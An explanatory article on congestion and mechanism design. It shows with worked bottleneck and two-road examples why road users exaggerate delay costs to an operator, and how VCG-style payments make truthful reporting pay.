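# Misreported Delay Costs in Shared Routing and the Mechanisms That Make Truthful Reporting Pay

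## Congestion, delay costs and the operator's problem

Congestion is the delay that vehicles cause one another when more of them want to use a road, runway or stretch of airspace than it can take at once. Some have to wait or take a longer route, and their losses vary widely. A ten-minute delay may cost a delivery firm a contract penalty and a Sunday driver almost nothing. The total loss therefore depends on who waits as well as on how long the queue is. In some systems, a central operator decides who waits. *Coarse Preference Reporting in the Bottleneck Model* (Sakai and Kawase, 2026) gives three examples where the operator can set when each vehicle passes: runway slots at airports, special lanes for automated vehicles, and crowded facilities that vehicles may enter only with a booking. The operator would do the most good by letting the vehicles with the highest delay costs go first. But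 only the users know their own delay costs, and those who exaggerate them get through sooner.

### Terms

An *agent* is anyone who wants to use the shared capacity and acts in their own interest, such as a driver, a vehicle, an airline or a company that runs robots. The *operator* is the central body that collects information from the agents and assigns routes, times or priority. An agent's *delay cost* is the money it loses per unit of delay, which transport economists also call its value of time. A *report* is what an agent tells the operator, and a *misreport* is a false report. Agents can report their delay cost and other things that only they know, such as their destination or when they would like to arrive.

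If an agent's trip is worth v dollars to it, its delay cost is c dollars a minute, it suffers d minutes of delay and it pays p dollars, then

utility = v − c × d − p.

A driver with a trip worth 50 dollars and a delay cost of 6 dollars a minute, who waits two minutes and pays 5 dollars, ends up with 50 − 12 − 5 = 33 dollars. *Social welfare* is the sum over all agents of trip value minus true delay cost. Payments cancel out because whatever one party pays, another receives. If every agent travels regardless, the trip values are fixed, so maximizing social welfare means minimizing total delay cost. Adding up in dollars assumes that a dollar counts the same whoever loses it, but a rich driver's high delay cost may partly reflect wealth rather than the urgency of the trip.

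A *mechanism* is a rule that turns reports into an assignment and, where the operator uses money, into payments. Chremos and Malikopoulos (2022), in *Mechanism Design Theory in Control Engineering*, introduce the idea with an example from the economist Eric Maskin. A parent wants to split a cake so that two children both feel they got at least half, but doesn't know how either child values the pieces. The parent can do this by letting one child cut and the other choose, without ever learning how they value the pieces.

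Two properties matter most for what follows. A mechanism is *strategyproof* if no agent can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Write u(r, R) for the utility of an agent who reports r while the others report R, calculated with the agent's true delay cost c. Strategyproofness then requires

u(c, R) ≥ u(r, R) for every agent, every r and every R.

This requirement is strong because it must hold for every R, and it lets an agent tell the truth without guessing what anyone else will do. A mechanism is *individually rational* if no agent ends up worse off than it would have been by staying out. An operator who charges a driver 60 dollars for a trip worth 50 violates this, even if traffic flows well as a result.

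In Chremos and Malikopoulos's formulation, the operator must maximize social welfare subject to truthful reports, voluntary participation and no outside subsidy. If the operator knew everyone's private information, this would be an ordinary, though possibly large, optimization problem. It is harder because the operator has to get that information from people who have a stake in the result.

### A bottleneck and two roads

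The first example is a bottleneck, a single lane through which one vehicle passes each minute. Vehicles A, B and C are all waiting at the entrance, and each minute of waiting costs them $6, $4 and $1 respectively. The first to go doesn't wait, the second waits one minute and the third waits two. They can go in six possible orders.

| Order | Cost to A | Cost to B | Cost to C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
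| A, B, C | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 6 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| B, C, A | 12 | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 8 | 0 | 14 |
| C, B, A | 12 | 4 | 0 | 16 |

The best order is A, B, C, at a total cost of 6 dollars. If two neighbours in the queue swap places, one waits a minute longer, the other waits a minute less, and no one else's wait changes. The swap lowers the total if it moves the vehicle with the higher delay cost forward. Any order other than highest to lowest delay cost can be improved by such a swap, so highest to lowest is best for a queue of any length. In a random order, each vehicle waits one minute on average, so the average total is 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 dollars. Knowing the delay costs therefore saves 5 dollars on average in this example.

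The bottleneck also illustrates a *congestion externality*, the delay cost that one agent's use of capacity imposes on the others. With A at the front, B and C each wait a minute longer than they would if A had stayed at home. That costs them 4 + 1 = 5 dollars, and A bears none of it.

The second example has two roads between the same two places. The first road always takes an hour. The second takes x hours when a share x of drivers uses it, so it takes half an hour with half the drivers on it and a full hour with all of them. Half the drivers lose 30 dollars per hour of travel and the other half lose 10.

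If drivers choose freely, they all take the second road, because it is never slower than the first and is faster whenever anyone stays off it. The trip then takes an hour, and the average cost is ½ × 30 + ½ × 10 = 20 dollars.

An operator who could direct the traffic would do better. Each driver on the second road saves 1 − x hours compared with the first, so the places there should go to the 30-dollar drivers first. As long as x is at most ½, only they are on it, and the saving averaged over all drivers is 30 × x × (1 − x). This rises until x = ½, where it reaches 7.5 dollars. Beyond that point the newcomers are 10-dollar drivers, and the average saving becomes 10 × (1 − x²), which falls as x grows. The best assignment therefore sends exactly the 30-dollar drivers to the second road:

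½ × 30 × ½ hour + ½ × 10 × 1 hour = 7.5 + 5 = 12.5 dollars.

The 10-dollar drivers are no worse off than under free choice, since they spend an hour on the road either way.

Most of the 7.5 dollars the operator saves per driver comes from keeping half the traffic off the second road. Choosing that half at random would cut the average journey from 60 to 45 minutes and the average cost from 20 to 15 dollars. To save the other 2.5 dollars, the operator has to keep off the drivers with lower delay costs, and so has to know which drivers those are.

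### Selfish choice when everything is known

The gap between 20 and 12.5 in the two-road example arises even if nobody lies. With 1,000 drivers, each one on the second road adds a thousandth of an hour, or 3.6 seconds, to the journey of everyone else there. When all 1,000 take that road, each driver adds about an hour in total to the others' journeys, worth about 20 dollars. Each driver's own journey would take just as long on the first road, so nobody has a reason to switch.

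The economist Arthur Pigou described two such roads in *The Economics of Welfare* in 1920, with carts in place of cars and without the numbers. The carts would spread out until both roads were equally troublesome, although shifting a few of them could greatly help those who remained on the crowded road, so a well-chosen tax on that road would improve matters. *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (McDonald, 2013) shows that Pigou meant the roads to illustrate a claim that competitive industries with diminishing returns produce too much. He did not have traffic in mind, though the passage gave him a reputation as the father of congestion charging. Frank Knight showed in 1924 that the example does not support Pigou's claim, because a private owner of the crowded road would charge the efficient price without any tax. Pigou dropped the example from the second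 edition, and transport economists took it up again only in the 1950s.

John Wardrop stated the subject's two standard principles in 1952. Under the first, all routes in use take the same time and no unused route would be quicker. Selfish drivers end up in this state. Under the second, the average journey time is as low as possible. *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2004) explains that the two generally differ because users do not pay for their external costs, and adds that real urban traffic is probably closer to the first.

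Wardrop's model assumes so many drivers that each one has a negligible effect on delay. Robert Rosenthal's *congestion games*, introduced in 1973, have a finite number of players. Each player picks a set of resources, such as the road segments that make up a route, and the delay on each resource depends only on how many players picked it. Rosenthal proved that such a game always has an equilibrium, a pattern of choices from which no single player gains by switching. His proof assigns each pattern a number, and when one player switches, this number changes by exactly as much as that player's own delay. Every switch that helps the player who makes it therefore lowers the number. There are only finitely many patterns, so these switches must eventually stop, and they can stop only at an equilibrium. Because the number is not the total delay, that equilibrium may still be bad for the group.

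A large literature measures how inefficient selfish routing can be by the *price of anarchy*, the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost. Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed the ratio in 1999, and Papadimitriou named it two years later. In *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved that for total travel time it never exceeds 4/3 when the time on each road rises linearly with traffic. The two-road example reaches this limit, with 60 minutes at equilibrium against 45 at the optimum. The ratio has no fixed limit when travel times can rise ever more steeply. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) gives the growth of the worst case as d/log d, up to a constant factor, for polynomials of degree d. Actual cities seem to do better than the worst case. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) estimates an upper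 bound on Singapore's ratio of between 1.11 and 1.22. All these figures value every driver's hour equally. In dollars, the ratio in the two-road example is 20/12.5 = 1.6, because it also counts the gain from putting the drivers whose time is worth most on the fast road.

### False reports to an operator who assigns the routes

Suppose now that gates let only listed vehicles onto the second road and all drivers go where the operator sends them, so selfish route choice is no longer a problem. The operator still has to decide which vehicles to list. If it asks drivers for their delay costs, a driver whose true delay cost is 10 dollars an hour can report 30 and get a half-hour journey instead of an hour-long one, which saves the driver 5 dollars. The gates can't prevent this, because the driver misreports before the list is drawn up and then follows every instruction.

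In the bottleneck example, vehicles have no choice of route. If vehicle C reports truthfully, it goes last and waits two minutes. If it claims to lose 7 dollars a minute while the others report honestly, it goes first and saves 2 dollars just by changing its report. Vehicles that lie in this way would naturally overstate their delay costs. *Incentive-based Decentralized Routing for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles using Information Propagation* (2021) studies a scheme in which vehicles report their value of time and payments depend on those reports. Even with these payments, under the paper's assumptions, a vehicle can expect to gain only by reporting more than its true value, and only within a limited margin.

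Misreporting and selfish route choice are separate failures. If everyone could see each driver's delay cost, misreporting would disappear because the operator would not need to ask for reports. Selfish route choice would remain, because the drivers in the two-road example did not need to know each other's delay costs to crowd onto the same road. Misreporting is the failure that matters for an operator who already assigns the routes, and it calls for a different analysis.

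*Social Cost Guarantees in Smart Route Guidance* (Serafino, Ventre and colleagues, 2019) covers both failures in one model. Drivers name a destination, the operator gives each a path, and drivers may lie about the destination, leave the path, or do both. If the assignment is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other assignment would help one driver without hurting another, then nobody can find a shorter path with room on it, and everyone stays on the path they were given. The assignment with the least total distance is Pareto optimal, so drivers follow it. But it is not strategyproof, because a driver can sometimes gain by naming a false destination. The lie can change where the operator sends the others, and therefore which roads have room for the liar. Without payments, no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a total distance below three times the minimum. Lying remains a problem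 even though selfish route choice is a mild one in this model, where roads have fixed capacities and do not slow down until they are full, and drivers can only stray onto roads with space left.

Sakai and Kawase get a similar separation in a different way. Their operator schedules every vehicle through a bottleneck and enforces the schedule, so vehicles choose neither their departure time nor their route. The private information is each vehicle's preferred arrival time, which it reports by picking a slot from a menu. In their main numerical case, 720 vehicles want to arrive within a six-hour period, but the bottleneck passes only 1.5 vehicles a minute, so it needs eight hours to serve them all. The schedule therefore starts before the period and ends after it, and a vehicle that wants to arrive near the start is scheduled too early. It can get a passage closer to its preferred time by reporting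 a later slot.

They then compare the mechanism with and without a toll, which is a charge for each arrival time that is the same for every vehicle. Without the toll, the largest gain from misreporting stays above some fixed positive amount however narrow the operator makes the slots. With the toll, under certain conditions on demand and costs, that gain shrinks toward zero as the slots narrow. If all vehicles reported honestly, the assignment would be equally good with or without the toll, so its only function in this setting is to encourage honest reporting. As the slots narrow, the toll also converges to the classical congestion toll, which economists designed to correct selfish choice. An operator with full control of the schedule might well conclude that it no longer needs such a charge, but dropping it would bring the misreports back.

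## Why agents misreport their delay costs, and what it does to welfare

An operator that asks agents for their delay costs, and charges nothing for priority, should expect exaggeration. The argument runs as follows:

1. Every agent prefers less delay to more, whatever its delay cost.
2. An agent that reports a higher delay cost gets less delay, or at worst the same.
3. Reports are free, and the operator can't check them.

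Conclusion: every agent reports the highest delay cost the operator will accept, and the reports tell the operator nothing.

Let d(r, R) be the delay an agent suffers when it reports r and the others report R. Without payments, its utility is v − c × d(r, R), where v is the value of the trip and c is the agent's true delay cost. Since v is fixed and c is positive, the agent does best with whichever report minimizes d(r, R), regardless of how large c is. A vehicle that loses 1 dollar a minute and a vehicle that loses 6 therefore have the same best reports, and the highest report allowed is always one of them. If the ceiling is 10 dollars a minute and the others all report 10, a vehicle that reports less goes to the back of the queue, so it has to report 10 as well.

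When agents differ only in delay cost, a rule without payments can be strategyproof only if an agent's own report has no effect on its own delay. Suppose that, with the others' reports fixed, a rule gives an agent less delay for reporting 6 than for reporting 1. An agent whose true delay cost is 1 then gains by reporting 6. If the rule does the opposite, an agent whose true delay cost is 6 gains by reporting 1. When agents want different things, such as different arrival times, the operator has more strategyproof rules to choose from.

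Friedrich, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Mechanism Design for Multi-Agent Path Finding*, consider drones and other vehicles that need collision-free routes. When two routes conflict, an agent has an incentive to exaggerate its delay cost so that the algorithm favours it. The algorithm then finds a good assignment for the reported costs, which may be bad for the true costs. The same thing can happen when the agents work for the operator. Bärtschi, Graf and Penna (2018), in *Truthful Mechanisms for Delivery with Agents*, consider a cargo company that hires couriers and wants to minimise energy use. Only the couriers know how much energy they use per kilometre, and a courier can claim a very high figure to get a shorter route.

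### How well the premises hold

The argument holds even if agents don't know their own delay costs. A driver who doesn't know whether a minute is worth 10 cents or 10 dollars still prefers less delay, and so reports the maximum. Ignorance matters more once a mechanism rewards honest reports, because agents then report what they believe their costs are, and they may be mistaken.

The operator decides whether high reports bring priority. Friedrich and colleagues point out that if it treats every agent's delay cost as 1 and every trip value as zero, it minimizes total travel time and agents have nothing to misreport. But it then loses any benefit from knowing which agents are in a hurry.

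Dealing with the same drivers repeatedly gives the operator only limited help in catching false reports, because after a smooth trip it can't observe what a delay would have cost the driver. It can notice that a driver claims an emergency every morning, and it could ration such claims so that a driver who makes one today has fewer left for later. Credit schemes are based on this idea.

That leaves honesty. Some people tell the truth even when lying pays, and road operators sometimes rely on it.

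### False carpools on toll lanes

The best-documented misreports on roads concern the number of people in the car. On the I-10 and I-110 toll lanes in Los Angeles, drivers set a switch on their transponder to show whether the car has one, two, or at least three occupants. The operator, Metro ExpressLanes, gives carpools discounts or free trips, which a driver travelling alone can claim by setting the switch to three.

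Many drivers lie to lower their tolls. In *Ask Laz* (2014), the Los Angeles Times reported official figures for the 110 lanes, where the violation rate was 11 percent with the highway patrol nearby and 24 percent without it. According to LAist's *Carpool cheaters may face a crackdown in toll lanes*, the transport authority estimated that about a quarter of drivers in the lanes were underpaying, in most cases by claiming to be a carpool while driving alone. So not everyone lies, although some of the remaining three quarters were genuine carpools with nothing to gain from lying. The lower violation rate near patrols suggests that some drivers are honest because they fear a fine.

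Figures from police stops are harder to interpret because officers choose whom to stop, so the figures don't measure how many drivers lie. BAIFA (2024), a public body that runs express lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, reported that 29 percent of 914 police contacts in the last quarter of 2023 led to citations over carpool occupancy. The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that about 72 percent of 971 contacts on the Highway 101 lanes in San Mateo County led to such citations. Nearly half of the trips on the San Mateo lanes were toll-free, and the operator didn't know how many of those drivers had been honest.

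One difference between lies about occupancy and lies about delay cost is that a camera can count the people in a vehicle but can't measure what a ten-minute delay would cost the driver. In 2020 Metro planned to start testing roadside cameras that make this count and compare it with the switch setting (Metro ExpressLanes, *Occupancy Detection System*).

The other difference is that the lie mostly saves money, since a solo driver can usually enter the lanes honestly by paying. When the lanes fill up and the operator restricts them to carpools, the lie is closer to one about delay cost, because it gets the driver access that isn't for sale. Either way, a false carpool takes up space. The Los Angeles Times, in *Bad traffic in L.A.’s toll lanes?* (2017), reported speeds as low as 30 miles an hour on part of the northbound 110 in the morning rush, which officials blamed on drivers who didn't pay.

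If roughly a quarter of drivers cheat when the lie is illegal and an officer can catch them, an operator would be unwise to rely on honest reports of delay costs, which nobody can check. The comparison is loose, though, because the toll-lane lie saves money as well as time.

### The cost of lies at the bottleneck

In the bottleneck example, vehicles A, B and C lose $6, $4 and $1 per minute of delay. If they report truthfully, they go in the order A, B, C, at a total cost of $6. Suppose instead that some of them report $10 per minute and the operator breaks ties at random.

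| Vehicles that report 10 | Order | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | 6 |
| A | A, B, C | 6 |
| B | B, A, C | 8 |
| C | C, A, B | 14 |
| A and B | A and B at random, then C | 7 |
| A and C | A and C at random, then B | 11.5 |
| B and C | B and C at random, then A | 14.5 |
| All three | Random | 11 |

If only C reports 10, it saves 2 dollars, but A and B each wait a minute longer, which costs them 6 + 4 = 10 dollars. The total cost therefore rises by 8 dollars, from 6 to 14. If all three report 10, the operator does no better than it would without reports, and loses the 5 dollars that true reports would have saved.

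One liar can do more damage than three. When all three vehicles report 10, the reports are useless, but when only C does, the operator puts the least urgent vehicle first. The vehicles that gain from being the first to lie are also the ones whose lies do harm. While the others are honest, B gains 4 dollars by exaggerating and C gains 2, but A gains nothing because it already goes first. Once B and C both lie, A waits two minutes unless it lies too, and A's lie lowers the total from 14.5 to 11.

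If lying has nothing to do with delay cost, partial honesty does help. Suppose each vehicle reports 10 with probability p and the truth otherwise. Two vehicles end up in the wrong order for certain if only the one with the lower delay cost lies, and half the time if both lie, so the probability is p(1 − p) + p²/2 = p − p²/2. Each such error costs the difference between their delay costs. The three differences here are 2, 3 and 5, which add up to 10, so the average total is

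6 + 10 × (p − p²/2).

With p = ¼, roughly the cheating rate on the Los Angeles lanes, this comes to about 8.2 dollars. The operator saves a little over half of the possible 5 dollars.

Exaggeration does no harm if everyone doubles their true figure, because 12, 8 and 2 produce the same order as 6, 4 and 1. But C could still get to the front by claiming more than 12, so uniform doubling wouldn't last.

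An agent can gain even when everyone lies. Compared with truthful reporting, A's cost rises from 0 to 6 dollars, B's stays at 4 and C's falls from 2 to 1. C would therefore vote against a system that detected every lie, unless someone compensated it.

For a queue of any length, the loss from a random order is half the sum of the differences between all pairs of delay costs, because each pair is in the wrong order half the time. Here the differences add up to 10, so the loss is 5 dollars. If the vehicles lost 5, 4 and 2 dollars a minute instead, the random order would still cost 11 dollars, but the differences would add up to only 6 and the loss would be 3 dollars. If all three had the same delay cost, every order would have the same total cost, so misreporting would cause no loss.

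The loss as a share of the random order's cost equals the average difference between two vehicles' delay costs divided by twice the average delay cost. In the original example, this share is 5/11, or 45 percent. For a long queue, it equals the Gini coefficient, which economists commonly use to measure income inequality.

### The cost of lies on the two roads

In the two-road example, half the drivers lose 30 dollars an hour and half lose 10. If they all claim 30, the operator still sends half the traffic to each road, since that is the best split for identical drivers. But it has to choose at random which drivers take which road.

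| | Average cost to 30-dollar drivers | Average cost to 10-dollar drivers | Average over all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No operator | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Operator, everyone claims 30 | 22.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Operator, everyone truthful | 15 | 10 | 12.5 |

Each 10-dollar driver who gets onto the faster road saves half an hour, worth 5 dollars, but pushes out a 30-dollar driver, who loses 15 dollars, for a net loss of 10 dollars. A quarter of all drivers displace someone this way, which gives the average loss of 2.5 dollars.

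Misreporting eliminates only a third of the savings the operator could have achieved, because the operator can still split the traffic evenly by counting vehicles. Even if the 10-dollar drivers took every place on the faster road, the average cost would be 17.5 dollars, still lower than with no operator. At the bottleneck, by contrast, one vehicle passes each minute whatever the order, so the operator can improve only the order.

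The loss again depends on the spread in delay costs. If half the drivers have a delay cost of h dollars an hour and the other half l, the loss when every driver exaggerates is (h − l)/8 dollars per driver. Changing the delay costs from 30 and 10 to 25 and 15 keeps the average the same but reduces the loss from 2.5 to 1.25 dollars. If both are 20, the loss is zero.

Bärtschi and colleagues give a worst-case limit for deliveries that follows the same pattern. A method that plans routes from the couriers' positions alone, ignoring how much energy each uses, produces routes that use at most 4 times the minimum total energy, multiplied by the ratio of the highest courier's energy use to the lowest. The guarantee weakens as the couriers' energy use becomes more unequal, though the typical loss may be far smaller than the limit.

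### How much delay costs differ in practice

Misreporting would hardly matter if people's delay costs were all similar. Two large studies have measured how much these costs vary, using choices that cost people real money.

Liftago, a taxi app in Prague, sends each ride request to a few nearby drivers, typically four. Drivers who want the job bid for it, and the rider sees each offer's price and waiting time before choosing one or none. *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time* (Buchholz, Doval and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1.9 million requests and 5.2 million bids from 2016 to 2018. In 58 to 70 percent of the auctions, depending on the time of day, riders could wait less by paying more. Because the same riders appear repeatedly, their choices show how much each would typically pay to save a minute.

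Riders valued their time at an average of 14.05 dollars an hour in the detailed results (the introduction gives 13.21). The top quarter of riders valued time about 3.5 times as highly as the bottom quarter. Buchholz and colleagues also split riders at the median by sensitivity to price and by sensitivity to waiting, which gave four groups with averages of 4.91, 13.85, 14.66 and 22.76 dollars an hour.

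Four equal groups with these averages have a Gini coefficient of about 0.24. By the queue formula, serving such riders in order of delay cost would cut the total cost of waiting by about 24 percent compared with a random order, which is substantial but much less than the 45 percent in the bottleneck example. The full spread is probably wider, since group averages leave out differences within each group and between one rider's urgent and ordinary trips. But these riders may not be typical of people on the road, because they use taxis and their wages, in a survey by the platform, were well above the city's average.

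In *The Value of Urgency*, Bento, Roth and Waxman (2020) studied the I-10 toll lanes in Los Angeles, where the toll changes every five minutes and drivers see it before they enter. For 9,054 accounts with at least five weekday-morning trips in 2013, they estimated how the toll each driver paid varied with the time saved and the predictability gained over the free lanes. Drivers paid an average of 8.19 dollars per hour saved, and the middle half of accounts ranged from 3.10 to 12.79. But most of what they paid was a fixed amount per trip that didn't depend on the minutes saved. It averaged 3.24 dollars, with the middle half of accounts between 2.30 and 4.05. Bento and colleagues call this amount the value of urgency and attribute it to penalties for being late at all, however short the delay.

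Urgency made up 81 percent of the average toll that these repeat users paid. The abstract gives 87 percent, which matches the result of dividing the same $3.24 by the lower average toll for all users.

Drivers are unlikely to pay the whole fixed part just because they overestimate how much time the lanes save. They would have to be wrong by 24 minutes on every trip, when the average saving is about four. The fixed part also rose, to 3.62 dollars, after the operator put up signs showing the time saved. Comfort or a feeling of safety is a more plausible explanation, since drivers might pay a fixed amount for those too. Bento and colleagues therefore compared weekday mornings with weekends, when fewer people have deadlines, and found an extra 2.41 dollars on weekday mornings. The study covers only drivers who chose to pay, so it can't show the spread among everyone on the freeway.

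If urgency matters this much, a single delay cost per minute describes many drivers badly. At the average figures, ignoring predictability, saving one minute is worth about 3.38 dollars and saving four minutes is worth about 3.79. An operator would also have to ask drivers about their deadlines, which they could misreport too.

Without reports, the operator apparently could not infer delay costs very well from the time of day. Among the Los Angeles drivers, the standard deviation of urgency was $0.99 between individuals but only $0.16 between hours of the week. In Prague, too, most of the variation was between riders.

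Riders' past choices would be a better guide to their delay costs because faster travel cost more. But if those choices earned free priority, patient riders would have a reason to sometimes pick a faster ride to look impatient.

### Other misreports, and lies in the other direction

Delay cost is only one of the things an agent can misreport.

- Trip value. Friedrich and colleagues assume that an agent won't travel if the trip costs more than it is worth, so the operator gives such a trip no weight. This limits how far an agent can exaggerate its delay cost alone. Take a trip worth 50 dollars that lasts five minutes on one route and seven on another. An agent that reports 10 dollars a minute appears to gain nothing from either route, so the operator has no reason to give it the shorter one. If it also claims that the trip is worth 100 dollars, the shorter route appears to be worth 20 dollars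 more to it than the longer one.
- Preferred time. In Sakai and Kawase's bottleneck, without a toll, a vehicle can get closer to the time it really wants by asking for a later one.
- Origin and destination. Friedrich and colleagues assume that agents report both truthfully, because a route to the wrong place is useless. In the model of Serafino and colleagues, false destinations can pay because drivers may leave the assigned route. Whether an operator should worry about false destinations therefore depends on whether it can enforce its routes.
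- The trip itself. An agent can keep quiet about a trip it no longer intends to make, as airlines did when they withheld flight cancellations.

Agents exaggerate their delay costs because high reports are free. If they have to pay what they report, they understate instead. Suppose A and B, with delay costs of 6 and 4 dollars a minute, are the only agents at the bottleneck. Going first saves a minute, and the operator gives that place to the higher reporter and charges it the amount it reported. If A truthfully reports 6, it pays 6 dollars to save a minute worth 6 dollars and gains nothing. If B reports 4, A can report 4.01, still go first and gain 1.99 dollars. So A wants to report just above what it expects B to report, and B reasons in the same way.

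Understating delay costs need not do harm. Suppose each vehicle knows only that the other's delay cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. If B reports half its delay cost, a report of r by A (up to 5) wins with probability r/5, and A's expected gain is (6 − r) × r/5. This is highest at r = 3, half of A's delay cost of 6. When both report half, the more urgent vehicle still goes first. But this outcome depends on each vehicle correctly guessing how the other will behave. If A expects B to report 2 and so reports 2.50, but B reports 3, B goes first and the total cost is 2 dollars higher than necessary.

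The Prague taxi drivers faced the same incentive from the seller's side. The winning driver receives the bid minus a 10 percent fee, so a driver who bids no more than the ride costs to provide makes no profit. Buchholz and colleagues estimate that drivers earned about 30 percent more than their costs. They inferred those costs by assuming that drivers bid to earn as much as possible, so the exact figure depends on that assumption.

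## Charging each agent for the delay it causes others

Agents overstate their delay costs when priority is free and understate them when they pay what they report. The *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism*, or VCG, removes both incentives by basing each agent's payment on the other agents' reports. The operator

1. picks the assignment with the highest social welfare according to the reports, and
2. charges each agent the welfare the others would have had without it, minus the welfare the others have with it.

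This charge, the *VCG payment*, equals the loss that the agent's presence causes the others. An agent that gets in nobody's way pays nothing.

In 1961, William Vickrey worked out the case of a single item for sale. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, because that is what the item was worth to the person who would otherwise have had it. Archer (2004), in *Mechanisms for Discrete Optimization with Rational Agents*, notes that some scholars credit the poet Goethe, who used the same rule in negotiations with publishers as early as 1797. Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended Vickrey's idea in the early 1970s.

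Suppose again that A and B, with delay costs of 6 and 4 dollars a minute, are the only agents at the bottleneck. When the winner paid the amount it reported, A wanted to report 4.01. Under Vickrey's rule, A pays 4 dollars whether it reports 4.01, 6 or 100, so it has no reason to guess what B will report.

### Why misreporting can't help

Take one agent and hold the others' reports fixed. For any assignment x, let v(x) be the agent's true trip value minus its true delay cost, and let O(x) be the same quantity added up over the other agents, according to their reports. Let H be the highest value of O that the operator could reach if the agent stayed out. The agent pays H − O(x), so

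utility = v(x) − (H − O(x)) = v(x) + O(x) − H.

The agent can't affect H, which depends only on the others' reports. Its own report matters only because it influences which assignment x the operator picks, and the agent wants the x with the highest v(x) + O(x). The operator picks the x with the highest reported welfare. If the agent reports truthfully, reported welfare equals v(x) + O(x), so the operator picks the assignment the agent wants, and no other report can lead to a better one.

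The argument holds whether or not the other agents report truthfully, so VCG is strategyproof. *Congestion Pricing* (Heller, Johnen and Schmitz, 2018) describes this as making each driver the residual claimant of total welfare. Each driver pays the cost that their report imposes on everyone else.

VCG can also handle private information other than delay costs. Sakai and Kawase point out that it would work in their bottleneck, where vehicles report preferred arrival times. But the operator has to find the best assignment, because only approximating it can give agents a reason to lie again. The operator also has to maximize total welfare, a requirement Archer lists among the mechanism's main drawbacks. If the operator mainly wants to shorten the longest wait, its goal no longer matches the agent's utility, and the proof of truthfulness fails.

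### The bottleneck with payments

Vehicles A, B and C lose 6, 4 and 1 dollars per minute of delay and go in that order. A pays 5 dollars for making B and C each wait a minute longer. B pays 1 dollar for making C wait a minute longer. C delays nobody and pays nothing. In a queue like this one, each vehicle pays the sum of the delay costs that the vehicles behind it report.

A vehicle can get any place in the queue by choosing a suitable report. If the other two report truthfully, its delay cost plus its payment in each place would be as follows.

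| Place | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 + 5 = 5 | 0 + 7 = 7 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| Second | 6 + 1 = 7 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Third | 12 + 0 = 12 | 8 + 0 = 8 | 2 + 0 = 2 |

Every vehicle does best in the place it gets by telling the truth. If C jumps to the front, it pays 10 dollars to save 2 dollars' worth of time. If B overtakes A, it pays 6 dollars more to save 4 dollars' worth of time. If A lets B go ahead, it pays 4 dollars less but loses 6 dollars' worth of time.

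The price of overtaking a vehicle is that vehicle's delay cost, so overtaking is worthwhile only for a vehicle that loses more per minute. If overtaking B cost 3 dollars instead of 4, a vehicle with a delay cost of 3.50 would overstate its cost to get past B. If overtaking B cost 5 dollars, a vehicle with a delay cost of 4.50 would understate its cost to stay behind. An operator that wants both the best order and truthful reports must therefore charge exactly these differences between places. It can add only a fee or refund that doesn't depend on the agent's own report. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved a general version of this in the 1970s.

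Drivers may still dislike the result. Including payments, the queue costs A 5 dollars, B 5 and C 2, or 12 in total. A random order would have cost them 6, 4 and 1 on average, or 11 in total. B and C are therefore worse off than with no priority at all, unless the operator gives them back some of the 6 dollars it collects. Some ways of refunding the money, however, would weaken the incentive to report truthfully. Drivers may fare better in other settings. Zakharenko (2020), in *Traffic Priority Mechanisms*, models self-driving vehicles on two merging roads and finds that, under mild conditions, truthful payments for priority benefit all parties.

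### Queues that new vehicles keep joining

Dolan's *Incentive Mechanisms for Priority Queuing Problems* (1978) gave an early statement of the rule for delay costs. Dolan considered users queuing at a service facility whose administrator needs to know their delay costs to serve them in the best order. He began with the tax that economists had recently proposed for public goods, then developed a more efficient mechanism. If the price of priority equals the marginal delay cost a user imposes on others, the user does best by revealing its true delay cost.

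The charge must also cover delay to users who haven't arrived yet. Suppose vehicle D, with a delay cost of 5 dollars a minute, reaches the bottleneck just after A has gone through. D goes ahead of B, which now waits two minutes instead of one. If the operator charges only for delay to vehicles that were present at the start, B loses 8 dollars in time and pays 1 dollar when it reports truthfully. If B had reported 7 at the start, it would have gone first and paid 7 dollars, so lying saves it 2. The lie delays A and D by a minute each, at a total cost of 11 dollars, but B's payment doesn't cover D's delay. If it did, lying would raise B's payment by 11 dollars and save it only 8 dollars in time.

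Rey, Levin and Dixit (2020), in *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions*, found the same problem at an intersection for automated vehicles. The vehicle at the front of each lane reports its delay cost, and the intersection serves one vehicle per second, starting with the highest report. They simulated a million vehicles on four lanes, with delay costs between $5 and $10 an hour. Under the version of Dolan's rule that ignores later arrivals, vehicles could lower their total cost by overstating their delay costs.

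The remedy is to charge each vehicle for the delay it is expected to cause, to vehicles already waiting and those still to come. In one example with three lanes, a driver whose time is worth 7 dollars an hour waits behind one vehicle with a higher reported delay cost and ahead of one with a lower one. The driver pays 0.45 cents, of which 0.13 cents is for vehicles that haven't arrived yet. With these payments, truthful reports were best on average almost everywhere in the simulation.

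This scheme requires the operator to forecast traffic, which the basic mechanism doesn't. When Rey and colleagues gave the four lanes different arrival rates but calculated payments from the average rate, truthful reporting was the best strategy only for drivers in the lane whose rate equaled the average. Basing payments on each lane's own rate fixed this, but the payments took more than 1,000 seconds per vehicle to compute for an eight-lane intersection. The scheme also takes no reports from vehicles further back in a lane, so a driver with an emergency can't pay for a less urgent driver ahead to go sooner.

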